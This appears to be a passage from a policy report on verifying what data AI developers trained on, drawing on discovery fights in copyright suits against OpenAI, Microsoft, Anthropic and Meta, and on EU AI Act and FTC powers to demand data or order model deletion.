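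OpenAI also tried to limit what the authors could search. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes a dispute over English Colang, a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of at least 20,000 words. That would have included most complete novels but not short stories or extracts, and the authors objected that they could not find every infringement that way. OpenAI replied that handing over the whole dataset would be burdensome and move it to a less secure system. In January 2025, almost two years after GPT-4's release, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset. The judge also kept its size and technical details secret and told the parties to agree on stronger security.

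The most detailed public rules for an inspection come from an agreement between Microsoft and the news publishers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (2025) covers data used to post-train OpenAI's models. Inspectors had to give Microsoft their names in advance, show identification, sign a log each day and leave their phones outside. Microsoft's staff could watch the inspection only from outside the room and only to prevent copying. The inspectors could write down file names, the number of matches and other statistics, but could not copy the data itself into their notes.

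Within those limits, they could ask Microsoft to install their own search software, and Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse. If they gave notice, they could also run automated searches around the clock. A safety inspector could use the same arrangement to run a classifier that detects virology papers.

The procedure was slow, however. Inspectors had to give five days' notice of a visit and seven days' notice of new software. Microsoft then had up to seven business days to supply a copy of any passage the inspectors wanted to show the court, or to object. An inspector who found something on the first day could have waited about two weeks after giving notice of the visit to get usable evidence.

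The suits themselves have taken much longer. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted material is "fair use", an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights to 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling in November. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6. Discovery can show what a company did years earlier, but it is too slow to check a model before release.

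### Deleted data and disputed searches

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' search results from one of the two virtual machines. The newspapers' lawyers described this as an accident, but they had to redo weeks of work at significant cost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage, and that no data was lost. In both accounts, the company under inspection controlled the machine that held the inspectors' results. Microsoft's later agreement reduced this risk by letting inspectors take away a copy of their notes at the end of each day.

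A more serious dispute, described in *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), concerns two datasets of pirated books. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded the books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes copies without permission. OpenAI turned them into the datasets Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. OpenAI later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors, who argue that the recovered versions are incomplete.

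A published hash of each original dataset would have settled that argument. Without one, the authors have to compare the files with whatever other records survive.

The authors also wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the books. OpenAI first told them it had stopped using the datasets, then withdrew that explanation and said the reasons were confidential legal advice. According to Legal Reader, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang noted that these were the only training datasets OpenAI said it had ever deleted. In November 2025 she ruled that OpenAI had lost the right to keep secret its messages with its lawyers about the deletion. Judge Stein overturned her ruling in February 2026, so even a court that can compel evidence could not get the full explanation.

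Copyright law may encourage developers to destroy training data that a verifier needs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows these cases, notes that another judge had faulted Anthropic for permanently storing pirated books in a library. A company that reads both cases might decide to delete questionable data soon after training. A rule requiring developers to keep training records would have to protect them from liability for doing so, or let them store hashes and descriptions instead of the books.

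In July 2026 the newspapers accused OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its own data. Their motion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), alleges that OpenAI repeatedly denied that it could run the searches they wanted in its training data and its records of ChatGPT's answers. They say an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, contradicted this when their lawyers questioned him under oath a second time. The public version of the motion blacks out what he admitted.

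The New York Times (2026) reports that the publishers want monetary penalties and other sanctions. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, San Mateo Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the newspapers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence, and that OpenAI has described its limits on sharing ChatGPT logs as a way to protect users' privacy. Judge Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for further arguments on the motion. If the allegation is true, the newspapers spent two years searching with worse tools than OpenAI had. An inspector with trillions of tokens to search may need the developer's own search system as much as the files.

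An inspector also depends on the developer to identify all the relevant files. The agreement in Microsoft's case let the company add data if it found more, and let the publishers ask for data found elsewhere. Microsoft said it had not taken part in other stages of training, and the publishers reserved the right to challenge this. The agreement has no step to confirm that the files on the computer were the ones used to train the model.

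Outsiders who suspect gaps in a developer's disclosures may need evidence of them before a court will order a further search. In January 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused a request for a further search of OpenAI's documents about how it had acquired training data. The authors suing OpenAI had pointed to "gaps" in the documents it had handed over, but the court found their reasons speculative.

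This matters less in a copyright case than it would for a safety rule. An author only has to find their book in the dataset, but an inspector who wants to confirm that a model was never trained on certain virus data has to know that no dataset is missing. None of the arrangements described here could have established this, because none compared the data with the model's weights or re-ran any training.

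### What discovery showed at Anthropic and Meta

Discovery in a suit against Anthropic produced a detailed history of how the company had acquired its books, which Judge William Alsup described in a June 2025 ruling. One of the founders downloaded Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books, in early 2021, and at least 5 million copies from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021. In 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least 2 million more from another pirate library. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them.

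Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train on the authors' books and to scan books that Anthropic had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The same text could therefore have different legal consequences depending on where Anthropic got it.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case as a trial over the pirated library approached. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times. Lawyers matched the catalogues of downloaded files against copyright registrations and removed duplicates, which reduced some 7 million copies to about 480,000 eligible works. The payment is roughly $3,100 per work before legal fees. Damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 per work, according to Judge Stein's order in the OpenAI case. At that rate Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, which helps to explain why it settled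 after winning on the question of training.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement therefore shows that evidence of where training data came from can cost a developer a lot of money, but not that it can remove a capability from a model.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers suing Meta obtained employees' messages as well as data. The messages showed staff discussing whether to download pirated books, and an internal memo recorded that the team had approval to use LibGen after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The writers' lawyers said in a court filing that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries. Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 gives the number of training tokens but does not mention LibGen. The messages also support what researchers had concluded from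 Llama's ability to reproduce whole books, that it was trained on them.

Discovery at Meta had limits too. Debevoise reports that the judge ordered Meta to produce more of its fine-tuning datasets because they might contain material from copyrighted books, but considered it too burdensome for Meta to produce the raw data used to make them. Raw data can be the most revealing part for a verifier, because filtering and rewriting may remove the signs of where a text came from.

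In June 2025 another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, mainly because the authors had not presented good evidence of harm to the market for their work. The source of the books could still matter in the New York cases. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief supporting the plaintiffs that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. If Judge Stein agrees, developers will have a stronger reason to keep proof that they obtained their data lawfully.

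### What regulators can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it has complied with the law. The Commission does not have to wait for a copyright holder to sue. A developer that supplies incomplete or misleading information risks the same fine as one that breaks the rule on public summaries. "Any additional information" that is necessary could include a training dataset, or the hashes and source records for one, though the article does not mention datasets.

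Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. This article also does not mention training data, whereas Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities access to the training data of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A frontier developer could argue that legislators would have used the same words in Article 92 if they had wanted the Commission to have that access. The AI Office's first requests for information do not settle how much of a dataset the office can inspect.

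Unlike the courts, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms developed with personal information its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

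These companies had made relatively small, single-purpose models. Applying the same remedy to a frontier developer would be much harder. The FTC would need to know which models had learned from the data, including models trained on other models' outputs, and only the developer is likely to have those records. Confirming the deletion would be even harder. The Everalbum order relied on the company's sworn statement, which makes lying a crime but does not rule out a hidden copy.

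In a 2023 demand, which The Washington Post published, the FTC also asked OpenAI what data it had used to train its models, where the data came from and how the company had obtained it. The FTC has not published the answers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Training data is not among the reported subjects, although questions about privacy could lead to it if a company had trained on its users' conversations.
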